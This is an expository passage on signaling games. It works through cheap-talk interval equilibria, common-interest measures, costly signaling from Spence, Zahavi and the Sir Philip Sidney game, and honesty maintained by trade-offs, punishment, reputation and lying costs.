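An equilibrium is possible if the sender names only an interval that contains the state. The receiver's best response is then the midpoint of the interval. At the cut-off between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between naming the lower and the upper one, since otherwise senders just to one side of the cut-off would switch. Call the cut-offs c₀ = 0, c₁, c₂ and so on up to 1. A sender in state cᵢ wants the act cᵢ + b, so this act must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

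cᵢ + b = ½ [(cᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ)/2 + (cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives a simple rule:

cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length a, their lengths add up to Na + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since a must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

With b = 1/20, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length 0.4/3, and the equilibrium looks like this:

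| State | Receiver's act | Information in the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 2.91 bits |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 1.58 bits |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.91 bits |

A sender at the upper cut-off, 0.467, wants the act 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both 0.300 and 0.733. With a bias of 1/100, up to seven intervals are possible. With a bias of 1/4, the lower of two intervals would have zero length. At that bias or any larger one, the signals therefore convey no information, and the receiver always chooses 0.5.

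Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a wide class of preferences, not only for squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they also supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

### Why the reports are coarse and not false

A sender in state 0.40 wants the act 0.45. Naming the true interval leads to the act 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while naming the top interval leads to 0.733, which is 0.283 too high. The sender would like to exaggerate slightly, but the signals are too coarse for that, and a large exaggeration leads to an act further from 0.45 than the truth does. This coarseness keeps the reports honest. It also explains why the intervals widen toward the top, because a higher interval deters false claims only if its midpoint is above the acts that the senders below it want.

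None of these signals misleads; the sender only withholds information. Each signal rules out part of the line and makes the true state more probable, by a factor of 7.5, 3 or 1.875. The last column of the table gives the logarithms of these factors, which average 1.40 bits. The words might still exaggerate the state. If senders in the middle interval all said "about 0.5", a receiver who knew how they used the phrase would still choose 0.30.

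The conflict leaves both parties considerably worse off, on average, than complete honesty would. Without signals, the receiver's average loss is 0.083 and the sender's is 0.086. The three-interval equilibrium reduces these losses to 0.016 and 0.018. If the sender revealed every state exactly, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender would lose only b², or 0.0025. But complete honesty is not an equilibrium, because once the receiver believes exact reports, the sender gains from exaggerating in almost every state.

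Communication depends on senders in different states wanting different acts. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) gives the example of a job market in which every worker, able or not, wants the highest possible wage. If workers could send any signal freely, they would all send the one that led to the highest wage, and it would convey nothing. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender in a low state wants a lower act than a sender in a high state, and the model's division of states into intervals depends on that difference.

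A sender can convey more information when there are several things to report. Sobel describes work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh on states with several independent components, each calling for its own act. A sender who wants more spending on each of two projects may be unable to say anything credible about either one's needs, but can credibly say which needs more, because exaggerating one project's needs would mean giving up money for the other.

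### Choosing among the interval equilibria

With a bias of 1/20, an equilibrium can have at most three intervals, but there are also equilibria with two intervals and with one. Crawford and Sobel favored the most informative equilibrium because, in the standard examples, both parties expect to do better in it. This gives them a reason to prefer that equilibrium but does not explain how they would reach it.

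Sobel describes a test that selects the same equilibrium. To pass, an equilibrium must leave a sender in the lowest state at least as well off as it would be if the receiver knew the state. With a bias of 1/20, that sender wants the act 0.05. If the receiver knew the state, the act would be 0, which is 0.05 away. The three-interval equilibrium passes because the act is 0.067, only 0.017 away. The equilibria with two intervals and one interval fail because their acts, 0.2 and 0.5, are more than 0.05 away.

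The three-interval equilibrium fails a stricter test, due to Joseph Farrell. If a sender coined a new signal meaning "the state is above 0.756" and the receiver believed it, the receiver would choose the act 0.878. The senders who prefer this to the act they currently get are exactly those above 0.756, so the new signal would be believable and its use would upset the equilibrium. Sobel reports Matthew Rabin's objection that the test rules out too much, since no equilibrium survives it in the leading examples. But the test does show that senders near the top always have a reason to separate themselves from the rest of their interval.

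Simulated evolution gives some support to the more informative equilibria. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) reduces the model to three equally likely states (0, 1 and 2), three signals and five possible acts. It uses populations of 100 senders and 100 receivers, with mutations so rare that each mutant strategy either dies out or takes over its population before the next one appears. It then calculates the share of time the populations would spend in each pattern of signaling over the long run.

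When the bias was below 0.4, senders nearly always used a different signal for each state. Between 0.4 and 1, they mostly separated state 0 and pooled states 1 and 2, which is a three-state version of intervals that widen toward the top. Above 1, the uninformative patterns dominated. Full revelation is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.5, but senders mostly stopped using it at 0.4, and the partial pattern remained common up to 1 even though it is an equilibrium only up to 0.75.

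A learning model gives a less favorable result. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen replace the sender with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each state, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff and sends messages with higher estimates more often. The receiver knows the algorithm's current policy and always responds optimally to it. They show that when the sender is biased, no outcome of the process is stable, including the interval equilibria.

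In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the algorithm usually settled into a pattern that kept changing. It pooled all the states above some threshold. Below the threshold, nearly every state had its own message, but that message kept drifting toward the one used for the state just above. Both sender and receiver earned more than in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues get this result with a receiver who keeps up with the drift, and they extend it to receivers who learn faster than the sender. A slow receiver would rely on an outdated code and might do much worse.

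In their model, a little noise can also have some of the same effects as a bias. Even when interests agree completely, the algorithm sometimes sends a random message to learn. The receiver therefore responds to extreme messages with acts closer to the middle. This gives the sender a reason to exaggerate, and states near the two ends of the scale end up pooled. With 21 states, the final codes still delivered between 98% and 99.7% of the possible gain from communication.

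### Measuring common interest in other games

Crawford and Sobel could express the disagreement as a single number because it has the same direction and size in every state of their model. In most games, the parties agree about some acts in some states and disagree about others. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez wanted a measure that would work for any such game, and chose one based only on how each party ranks the acts.

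With three acts, there are three pairs of acts to compare in each state. A pair is discordant if the sender prefers one of the two acts and the receiver prefers the other. The measure, C, averages the number of discordant pairs over the states and rescales it, so that 1 means identical rankings in every state and 0 means reversed rankings in every state. With three equally likely states there are nine pairs in all, and

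C = 1 − (number of discordant pairs)/9

Skyrms's three-state game has two discordant pairs, one in each of the states that the sender blurs, so its C is 0.78.

To see how C relates to communication, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games at each of its ten possible values. Each game had three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, and its 18 payoffs were random whole numbers from 0 to 99. They searched each game by computer for a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state.

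The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C, from a small minority at the lowest values to most games at C = 1. The search method can miss equilibria, so these shares may be too low. They also describe games with random payoffs, which give no special weight to the situations that animals or people commonly face.

The most information that any game supported also rose with C, though in steps, and was already quite high at the lowest values of C. Yet one game with a high C had an equilibrium that transmitted only 0.03 bits. C therefore predicts whether communication is possible much better than it predicts how much information a particular equilibrium carries.

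### When the receiver needs the information

Even at C = 1, about one game in nine had no informative equilibrium. In these games the same act is best in every state, so the receiver can ignore the signal. With three states, three acts and random payoffs, the chance of this is 3 × (1/3)³, or 1/9.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez define contingency of payoff as the degree to which a party needs different acts in different states. They measure it separately for each party by comparing how that party ranks the acts in different states. It is high if the acts that are good in one state are bad in the others, and zero if the ranking never changes.

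The effect of low contingency depends on which player has it. A receiver with low contingency can do well without signals, so informative equilibria are rare. A sender with low contingency prefers the same act every time, but the receiver may still want to vary it. In that case, informative equilibria are most common at intermediate values of C, where the two can compromise. At higher values, the receiver would also prefer a single act, so there would be nothing to communicate.

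This is consistent with Sobel's point that communication fails when senders in every state rank the acts alike, because senders who agree about the best act can disagree about the others or about gambles between acts. Suppose every sender prefers act 1 to act 2 and act 2 to act 3, but act 2 is nearly as good as act 1 in one state and nearly as bad as act 3 in another. If the receiver answers one signal with act 2 and the other with a coin toss between acts 1 and 3, the senders in these two states will choose different signals.

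### Information between parties with reversed preferences

A few games had informative equilibria even at C = 0, where the act that the sender likes best is always the one the receiver likes least. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example, with the sender's payoff first in each cell:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
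| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In state 1, the sender ranks the acts 2, 1, 3 and the receiver ranks them in the opposite order, 3, 1, 2. Their rankings are also opposite in the other states. At the informative equilibrium, the sender uses signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 3, and each signal with probability 1/2 in state 2. The receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1. It responds to signal 2 by choosing act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

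After signal 1, state 1 has a probability of 2/3 and state 2 has a probability of 1/3. The receiver's average payoff is 4.67 from act 1, 2 from act 2 and 4 from act 3, so it chooses act 1. If it knew that the state was 1, it would choose act 3, and the sender would get nothing. Pooling the two states protects the sender in state 1 because the receiver has to allow for state 2, where act 3 would earn the receiver nothing.

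After signal 2, state 2 has a probability of 1/3 and state 3 has a probability of 2/3. All three acts then earn the receiver 2 on average, so it is willing to mix them. Its mixture in turn keeps the sender in line:

| | Sender's payoff from signal 1 | Sender's payoff from signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5 | 4 |
| State 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3 | 2 | 2 |

The sender strictly prefers signal 1 in state 1 and is indifferent in the other two states, so it has no reason to change its strategy. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

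In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) explain such cases by saying that each party bundles options for the other. The receiver always faces state 1 as part of a bundle that is two thirds state 1 and one third state 2. Averaged over that bundle, act 1 earns the sender 4, as much as any other act does, and it is also the receiver's best act. So the two parties can agree about a mixture of states even though they disagree completely about each state.

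The equilibrium is very fragile. The receiver already answers signal 1 with act 1, and it loses nothing by answering signal 2 the same way. If it drifts into doing so, its acts stop varying and no longer carry any information. The information also benefits neither party. If the receiver always performed act 1, the sender's average payoff would be 3 and the receiver's 3.33, the same as at the informative equilibrium.

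In another of their games, both parties do gain:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1, 8 | 8, 1 | 0, 6 |
| Act 2 | 3, 7 | 6, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Act 3 | 8, 1 | 1, 8 | 5, 3 |

The sender and receiver again rank the acts in opposite orders in every state. At equilibrium, the sender uses signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 3, and signal 1 with probability 4/7 in state 2, sending signal 2 otherwise. The receiver responds to signal 1 with act 2, and to signal 2 with act 1 with probability 5/7 and act 3 otherwise. The sender's average payoff is 3.48 and the receiver's is 5.05. Without signals, the receiver could get no more than 5, and the sender would then get at most 3.33. The gains are small, and this equilibrium is also fragile because the sender loses nothing by sending signal 2 in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found other games at C = 0 in which the information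 was less easily lost.

They built this game to answer a possible objection to C, which is that it depends only on how the parties rank the acts and so leaves out a kind of common interest. In state 1 of the previous game, for example, act 1 is both parties' second choice, but it earns each of them 5, almost as much as their first choice. A stricter measure adds an imaginary fourth act that gives each party its own average payoff in the state. This measure is above zero in the previous game because both parties rank act 1 above their average in state 1. It is exactly zero in the game with the small gains, yet the signals still carry information.

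### Why constant-sum conflict is different

In a game of pure conflict, or constant-sum game, the two payoffs in a given state add up to the same total whatever the receiver does, so one party can gain only what the other loses. All such games have reversed rankings, but so do many games that are not constant-sum. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that informative equilibria exist in constant-sum games, and a short argument shows that any information there would be useless.

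Let V be the most that the receiver can earn on average by ignoring the signals. At equilibrium the receiver earns exactly V. It can't earn less, because it could start ignoring the signals. It can't earn more, because the sender could send the same signal in every state, and the receiver's response to an uninformative signal earns at most V.

Suppose that in some state one signal would earn the sender more than another. The sender could use the better signal in that state and the worse one in every other state. This would keep the receiver's payoff below V and earn the sender more than it gets at equilibrium, which is a contradiction. In every state, therefore, all the signals in use must lead to the same payoffs, even if the receiver responds to them with different acts.

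The first of the two games above comes close to this limit. The payoffs always add up to 6 in state 2 and to 3 in state 3, but in state 1 they add up to 10 for act 1 and 6 for the other acts. If act 1 gave the receiver 1 instead of 5 in state 1, the total there would be 6 for every act and the game would be constant-sum. The rankings would still be reversed in every state, but after signal 1 the receiver would get only 2 from act 1, compared with 4 from act 3. The receiver would therefore switch to act 3, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Stable communication between opponents depends on some outcome having a higher combined payoff than the others, even if neither player ranks it first.

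### Which of these equilibria evolution reaches

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith then used the replicator dynamics to test whether populations would reach these equilibria. They again generated 1,500 random games at each of the ten values of C, and ran each game from 1,000 random starting mixtures of sender and receiver strategies, for a total of 15 million runs. After 1,000 units of time, they checked whether the acts carried more than 0.001 bits of information about the state.

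The share of runs that ended with communication rose steadily with C. Across the ten values of C, it had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games that have an informative equilibrium. So for most levels of common interest, the static count of equilibria is a good guide to how often communication evolves.

Equilibrium analysis is a poor guide to whether communication lasts at C = 0. No more than about 2% of runs there still had communication at the end, and none of these was approaching an informative equilibrium. The information persisted in cycles or in play that looked chaotic. Across their two studies, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found 24 games at C = 0 that have an informative equilibrium. In every one, some starting points led to lasting communication, but no run approached the equilibrium. The lowest value of C at which any run approached an informative equilibrium was 0.22, where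 the parties agree about two of the nine pairs.

The first worked game shows why a population might circle such an equilibrium. Suppose receivers begin to answer signal 2 with act 2 slightly too often. Senders in state 2, who earn nothing from act 2, move to signal 1. Signal 2 then comes mostly from state 3, so receivers do better with act 3. But senders in state 2 want act 3 most, so they return to signal 2, and receivers do better with act 2 again.

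Martínez and Godfrey-Smith traced a cycle of this kind in one of their random games, where the receivers' behavior lagged the senders' by about three units of time. The information in the acts stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 bits throughout. While the rest of the code changed, senders never used one of the signals in state 1, so receivers could always rely on it to rule that state out.

These cycles may not persist under much noise. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added random mutation, with each type changing to some other type at a rate of 0.5%, no run at C = 0 ended with communication, though communication still rose steadily with C. The mutation was uniform, so every strategy kept reappearing, and they leave open whether more structured mutation would have the same effect.

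## What makes fully honest signaling stable

A sender that relies on cheap talk cannot prove that it isn't exaggerating, so a conflict of interest limits what it can convey. In the 1970s an economist and a biologist each proposed that a costly signal can provide that proof. If senders would lose more than they gain by faking a signal, signals can fully reveal the state despite the conflict of interest. This outcome is called a separating equilibrium.

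### Degrees and peacocks' tails

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot observe ability. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes how a person may knowingly pursue a degree in a field they are unlikely to use, because graduating shows that they are able enough to graduate.

Suppose an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1, and schooling doesn't change how much either produces. A year of school costs the able worker the equivalent of 0.5 in wages and the less able worker, who finds it harder, the equivalent of 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y years of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises either worker's wage by 1. The able worker enrolls if y is below 2, since the total cost is y/2, while the less able worker, whose cost is y, stays out of school if y is above 1. Any requirement between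 one and two years therefore separates them.

Using school to prove ability can leave every worker worse off. If half the workers are able and nobody goes to school, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. If employers require a year and a half of school for higher pay, able workers keep 1.25 after the cost of school and the others earn 1.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi applied a similar idea to animals in 1975. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes him easier for predators to catch, and Zahavi argued that peahens can trust it for that reason. He wrote that "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste" (quoted in *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025). Many biologists doubted this idea, known as the handicap principle, until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it.

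In Grafen's worked example, a male's fitness is

pʳ × qᵃ

where a is the size of his display, q is his quality, p is the response he gets from females and r is a constant. The factor qᵃ is his chance of survival. Each extra unit of display cuts that chance to 70% of its previous value if his quality is 0.7, but to 50% if his quality is 0.5. If the extra unit also multiplies his mating success by 1.6, the better male gains, because 1.6 × 0.7 is 1.12, and the worse male loses, because 1.6 × 0.5 is 0.8. Honesty in the model depends on this difference between males. Grafen nevertheless drew Zahavi's stronger conclusion, which *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022) quotes: stable signaling "necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste".

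### The Sir Philip Sidney game

In 1991, the biologist John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a much simpler game, the Sir Philip Sidney game. It is named after the English statesman who, lying wounded on a battlefield, gave his water to a comrade whose need he said was greater. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997) analyze the game in full in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*

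The receiver, or donor, holds the water. The sender is needy with probability m and healthy otherwise, and only the sender knows which. Their chances of survival are:

| | Donor gives the water | Donor keeps the water |
|---|---|---|
| Needy sender | sender 1, donor 1 − d | sender 1 − a, donor 1 |
| Healthy sender | sender 1, donor 1 − d | sender 1 − b, donor 1 |

Going without water hurts a needy sender more than a healthy one, so a is larger than b. The sender can stay silent or send a signal that reduces its survival by c. The sender and receiver are relatives, such as a chick and its parent, so each also benefits when the other survives. The model therefore adds k times the other's survival to each party's own, where k is their relatedness.

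At the separating equilibrium, only needy senders signal and the donor gives only after a signal. A needy sender that signals gets 1 − c + k(1 − d), and by staying silent it would get 1 − a + k. It prefers to signal if a is greater than c + kd. A healthy sender makes the same comparison with b in place of a, and it must prefer silence. Both requirements hold if

a > c + kd > b

The donor must also want to help a needy relative and refuse a healthy one. Giving costs the donor d and earns it k times the relative's gain, so this requires

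ka > d > kb

The two parties are in conflict when b is greater than kd, because a healthy sender would then take free water that the donor would rather keep. To keep senders honest, a signal must reduce the sender's fitness by at least b − kd, which is exactly what a healthy sender would gain from lying if the signal were free.

Suppose a is 0.7, b is 0.3, d is 0.2 and k is 0.5, the relatedness of parent and child. Then kd is 0.1, and the signal must cost between 0.2 and 0.6. At a cost of 0.25, the sender's payoffs are:

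| | Signal | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Needy sender | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Healthy sender | 1.15 | 1.20 |

The donor gets a higher payoff by giving the water after a signal (1.175, versus 1.025 for keeping it) and by keeping it after silence (1.35, versus 1.30 for giving). Neither party can gain by changing strategy. If signaling did not reduce the sender's payoff, a healthy sender would get 1.40 by signaling, and honest signaling would no longer be stable.

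The model also showed that free signals can be reliable in a range of cases where the sender and donor do not disagree. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he had not thought of this beforehand. In this example, the two do not disagree if b is below 0.1, because a healthy sender then gains less from the water than it loses through the harm to its relative.

### When honesty costs more than it is worth

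Honest signaling can be stable even when both players would do better without signals. If half of all senders are needy, honest signaling at a cost of 0.25 gives the sender an average payoff of 1.175 and the donor 1.263. Without signals, the donor's best policy would be to give the water every time, which yields 1.40 for the sender and 1.30 for the donor. Both payoffs would still be higher without signals if the signal cost only the minimum of 0.2.

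When only a fifth of senders are needy, both players do better with honest signaling than with no signals. Without signals, the donor would never give, and the sender would average 1.12 and the donor 1.31. Honest signaling raises these averages to 1.19 and 1.315.

Bergstrom and Lachmann explain why the two cases differ. The minimum cost of the signal depends on what a healthy sender would gain by lying, not on how many senders are healthy, but its value depends on how often it changes the donor's decision. When need is common, the donor would usually give anyway, so the signal only prevents some unnecessary gifts.

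They found the same problem in a version of the game by Rufus Johnstone and Grafen, in which each party's chance of surviving without the water can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and signals can have any strength. They compared honest signaling with guesswork, where the donor decides from its own condition alone. Both parties do better with guesswork when their relatedness is below about 0.82. At a relatedness of 0.5, honest signaling raises the donor's payoff by 0.010 over never giving, while guesswork raises it by 0.031. The sender gains 0.083 from honest signaling and 0.109 from guesswork.

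Relatives can reduce signaling costs by conveying less information. In a companion paper, *Signalling among relatives. II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, Bergstrom and Lachmann show that the game has many signaling equilibria besides the fully revealing one. *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* adds that cost-free signals can be stable and sometimes more efficient than costly ones, but that they convey relatively little information, especially between distant relatives. Coarse signals, like the intervals in Crawford and Sobel's model, leave senders with fewer lies that would benefit them.

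### The cost of lies that nobody tells

In the numerical example, the signal costs a needy sender 0.25, but that cost doesn't keep anyone honest. Separation requires the signal to cost a needy sender less than 0.6 and a healthy sender more than 0.2. Maynard Smith gave both senders the same cost, but if the signal cost a healthy sender 0.25 and a needy sender nothing, healthy senders would still stay silent and no sender would bear a cost. With half the senders needy, the donor would then average 1.325, more than it gets by always giving.

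*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that, in general, signals can be honest without harming honest senders. In its simplest model, a sender can claim any quality up to its true one without harm, but a higher claim kills it. Every sender therefore reports its quality exactly and is unharmed.

Real costs are unlikely to be so abrupt, but smoother ones can also keep signaling honest. At an honest equilibrium, claiming slightly more must raise a sender's cost as much as its benefit, or senders would exaggerate. This fixes only the slope of the cost curve at the honest claim. The curve can be almost flat up to a point just below that claim and then bend sharply upward, so that an honest sender's total cost is very low. Lachmann and colleagues constructed a cost curve for Grafen's model that keeps honest senders' costs below 0.01.

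Such a curve does not always exist in nature. If begging attracts predators, it may endanger hungry and well-fed chicks equally, so honest chicks face the same risk as dishonest ones.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, work out every smooth cost function that supports honesty in a broad class of games. Let z be the amount of food that a chick asks for and ẑ the amount that the parent wants to give a chick in that condition. The food is worth B(z) to the chick, which would like more than ẑ. The begging adds a further term, T, to its fitness:

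T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − [½B″(ẑ) + ε](z − ẑ)² + …

Here B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B, and ε is any positive number. The second term cancels the chick's wish for more food at ẑ, and the third makes any departure from ẑ a loss. Near ẑ, the chick's total fitness simplifies to

B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

This is highest when the chick asks for exactly ẑ. D is what an honest chick gains or loses by sending the signal. It raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak, so it can be negative, zero or positive, and honest signals can be harmful, neutral or beneficial in themselves. When the parts of fitness multiply, as in Grafen's model, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be neutral or beneficial.

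Grafen's result came from two further assumptions, that stronger signals always reduce the sender's fitness more and that the worst senders send no signal and lose no fitness. Every better sender must then lose some fitness by signaling. Számadó and colleagues object to treating this result as a law for all honest signals, but not to using the assumptions, which may be realistic for some species.

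*A general signalling theory* proposes replacing costs with trade-offs. A trade-off exists when a sender can get more of one thing only by accepting less of another, such as survival for mating success. Honesty requires good and bad senders to face different trade-offs, which can differ in either cost or benefit. Spence's workers earn the same wage for a degree but have different costs of getting it, whereas Maynard Smith's senders have the same cost but different benefits, because the water is worth 0.7 to one and 0.3 to the other. If the trade-offs are identical, Számadó and colleagues expect dishonesty. For example, an edible butterfly that can produce a toxic species' wing pattern with the same trade-off will do so.

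### What the handicap principle still explains

Grafen has since helped to revise the theory. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) accept that honest signals can have almost no cost. But they argue that low-cost and high-cost signals belong in one theory of costly signaling, because both are kept honest by the high cost of faking them. They also try to explain why only some signals become extravagant.

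In their model, each male has a tail length that is best for flying, and it is longer for better males. Females can therefore use tail length as a clue to quality before it has evolved as a signal. Once they do, males gain by growing their tails beyond the best length for flight. How much they exaggerate depends on the slope, meaning how steeply the best length for flight rises with quality. When the slope is steep, a poor male would have to depart far from his own best length to match a good one, so good males need little exaggeration to stand out. A shallower slope makes imitation easier, so good males must exaggerate more. With the model's other parameters set to 1, the exaggeration levels off at 1 divided by the slope, so halving the slope doubles the exaggeration. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that barn swallows' tails may have started with a steep slope and peacocks' with a shallow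 one.

The mathematics is no longer much disputed. Waste is not the general reason signals are reliable, and Grafen's newer model does not need it to be. Számadó and colleagues still want to drop the term "costly signaling" because it draws attention to costs and away from benefits. But their own principle, that lying must not benefit the signaler, is close to the definition of an honest equilibrium, so it predicts little on its own. To predict which animals will have costly signals, a biologist has to specify the trade-off, as Biernaskie and colleagues do for tails, and then measure it in the field.

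### Punishment, reputation and signals that are hard to fake

Receivers can punish dishonest signalers. A male sparrow's black bib advertises his fighting ability and takes very little energy to grow. Other sparrows can test that ability by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen cannot test a male's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later, in his offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict low-cost signals where interests agree or receivers can check the signal, and costly signals elsewhere.

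Punishment deters lying if the chance of catching a lie, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from lying. In the Sidney game with a free signal, a healthy sender gains 0.2 by lying, so a penalty of 0.5 is enough if the donor catches more than 40% of lies. If the donor also wrongly punishes 10% of honest signals, each honest sender loses 0.05 on average, even though the signal itself is free. Because such errors harm honest senders, Lachmann and colleagues expect selection to favor precise signals. A sparrow whose bib others misread, for example, gets into fights it did not provoke.

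Socially imposed costs have two advantages over production costs. Senders tend to evolve less costly ways to produce a signal, which can undermine its honesty, but they can't reduce a penalty that receivers control. The signal can also take any form, since its reliability does not depend on its production cost. Lachmann and colleagues use this argument to explain how words can be used honestly even though saying them takes almost no effort.

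The receiver must still have a reason to check and punish. A donor in the Sidney game loses half of whatever it takes from its relative. If no one lies, a donor that spends resources checking claims catches no liars and would do better to stop. Two well-known overviews of the field excluded punishment from costly signaling partly because punishment needs explaining. Fraser (2011) replies in *Costly signalling theories* that this is no reason to exclude it.

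Reputation can also keep signaling honest without a separate penalty. Several species, from ground squirrels to vervet monkeys, ignore or ostracize individuals that often give unreliable signals, according to *How online misinformation works* (2025). The strength of this threat depends on how often the parties meet and how much the liar stands to lose.

Suppose that the Sidney game repeats with a free signal, that the sender is needy a fifth of the time, and that a donor who discovers a lie ignores the sender from then on. Since this donor never gives without a credible signal, the liar gains 0.2 from the lie but then loses 0.6 whenever it is needy, or 0.12 per meeting on average. Honesty is the better strategy if the sender can expect more than 1.67 further meetings, so the chance of another meeting must always be above 62.5%. If the donor discovers only half of all lies, that chance must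 be above 77%.

The same threat fails if senders are needy half the time. A donor who ignores signals then does best by always giving, so a liar who has lost credibility still gets the water every time. Losing credibility hurts a sender only if the receiver's default act is bad for the sender.

Some signals may be physically hard to fake. A red deer's roar, for example, may reveal his size because the length of his vocal tract shapes the sound. Számadó and colleagues object that it is difficult to tell whether an animal cannot fake such a signal or merely would not benefit from doing so. They add that a physical constraint needs an evolutionary explanation, since selection might otherwise have found a way around it. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that selection favors a causal link between quality and signal because it spares animals the loss of fitness that dishonest signals cause.

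### Lying costs and inflated claims

People often face lying costs that are neither zero nor prohibitive. A company can falsify its accounts, but this takes effort and an auditor may notice. Some people also dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such costs to Crawford and Sobel's model. If a sender in state x claims that the state is m, its payoff is now

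−(y − x − b)² − L(m − x)²

where y is the receiver's act, b is the sender's bias and L measures how heavily lying costs weigh. A small lie costs little, and each further exaggeration costs more than the last.

With the earlier bias b of 0.05 and L = 0.5, a receiver who works out the true state and acts on it chooses an act 0.05 below what the sender wants. Raising the act slightly is worth 2b, or 0.1, per unit to the sender. The cost of claiming more rises at a rate of 2L times the exaggeration, which equals the exaggeration itself. This gain and cost balance when the sender overstates the state by b/L, or 0.1. The exaggeration starts at zero at the bottom of the scale and quickly approaches this level.

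A sender in state 0.50 claims 0.60, and the receiver, who expects this much exaggeration, correctly chooses 0.50. If the sender truthfully claimed 0.50, the receiver would wrongly take the state to be about 0.40. Senders keep exaggerating, even though it hurts them and fools no one, because each would be worse off if it alone stopped.

Near the top, senders run out of higher claims to make. Every sender above 0.878 claims to be at 1, and the receiver responds with 0.939. Kartik shows that some such pooling remains however large the penalties for lying are, as long as the scale has a top and the sender in the highest state incurs the smallest penalty by telling the truth. On a scale without an upper limit, even tiny penalties for lying can support full separation.

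Lying costs still greatly improve communication in this example. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.016 with cheap talk to 0.00015, and the sender's falls from 0.018 to 0.007, even though the sender now incurs a lying cost when it exaggerates. Lying costs can also make communication possible where cheap talk conveys nothing. With a bias of 0.3, any L above 0.05 lets the sender convey some information in the equilibria that Kartik studies.

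Lying costs also change whether a receiver should ask for a report at all. Wouter Dessein had shown that, in the standard example, a receiver does better to let the sender decide whenever cheap talk could convey any information. With a bias of 0.05, the receiver loses 0.0025 by delegating, much less than by relying on cheap talk. With lying costs of 0.5, asking for a report is much better than delegating. Kartik calculated that communication beats delegation at every bias when lying costs exceed 0.25.

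Credulous receivers can also limit exaggeration, even without audits or penalties. If the receiver might take a claim literally, a sender that exaggerates too much risks prompting a higher action than even the sender wants.

At the opposite extreme from cheap talk, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the receiver can then learn every sender's state. Senders in the best state prove it, so silence implies a lower state. Senders in the next-best state then gain by proving theirs, and so on down to the worst. This works only if every sender can prove its state and the receiver takes silence as a sign of a low state.

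### Stability and the likelihood that honesty evolves

Like the test for evolutionary stability in Lewis's game, these conditions show that honesty can last, but not that a population will reach it. In the Sidney game with a fifth of senders needy and a signal cost of 0.25, a population might start with nobody signaling and donors never giving. A needy mutant that signals then loses 0.25 and gains nothing. Signaling benefits the mutant only if more than 42% of donors would already respond to a signal that no one has been using. If the signal cost is 0.5, the figure is 83%. A higher cost discourages lying but also makes honest signaling harder to start.

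Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, measured how serious this obstacle is. They generated 1,000 random versions of the Sidney game in which interests conflict and full honesty is an equilibrium, then ran the replicator dynamics on each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half the games, only a tiny share of starting populations led to honest signaling. Honest signaling was generally more likely to evolve when signals reduced the sender's fitness less.

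Simulations that start from random points may understate how likely honest signaling is to evolve in nature. In the scenario that Biernaskie and colleagues describe, females already respond to a trait because it reflects quality, so they also respond to the first males that exaggerate it. But their model compares equilibria and does not show how a population reaches one. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their 2023 analysis, and note that a population may instead settle in a state where some senders are dishonest. In Kane and Zollman's simulations, partial honesty of this kind evolved more often than full honesty.

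## Stable mixtures of honest and dishonest signals

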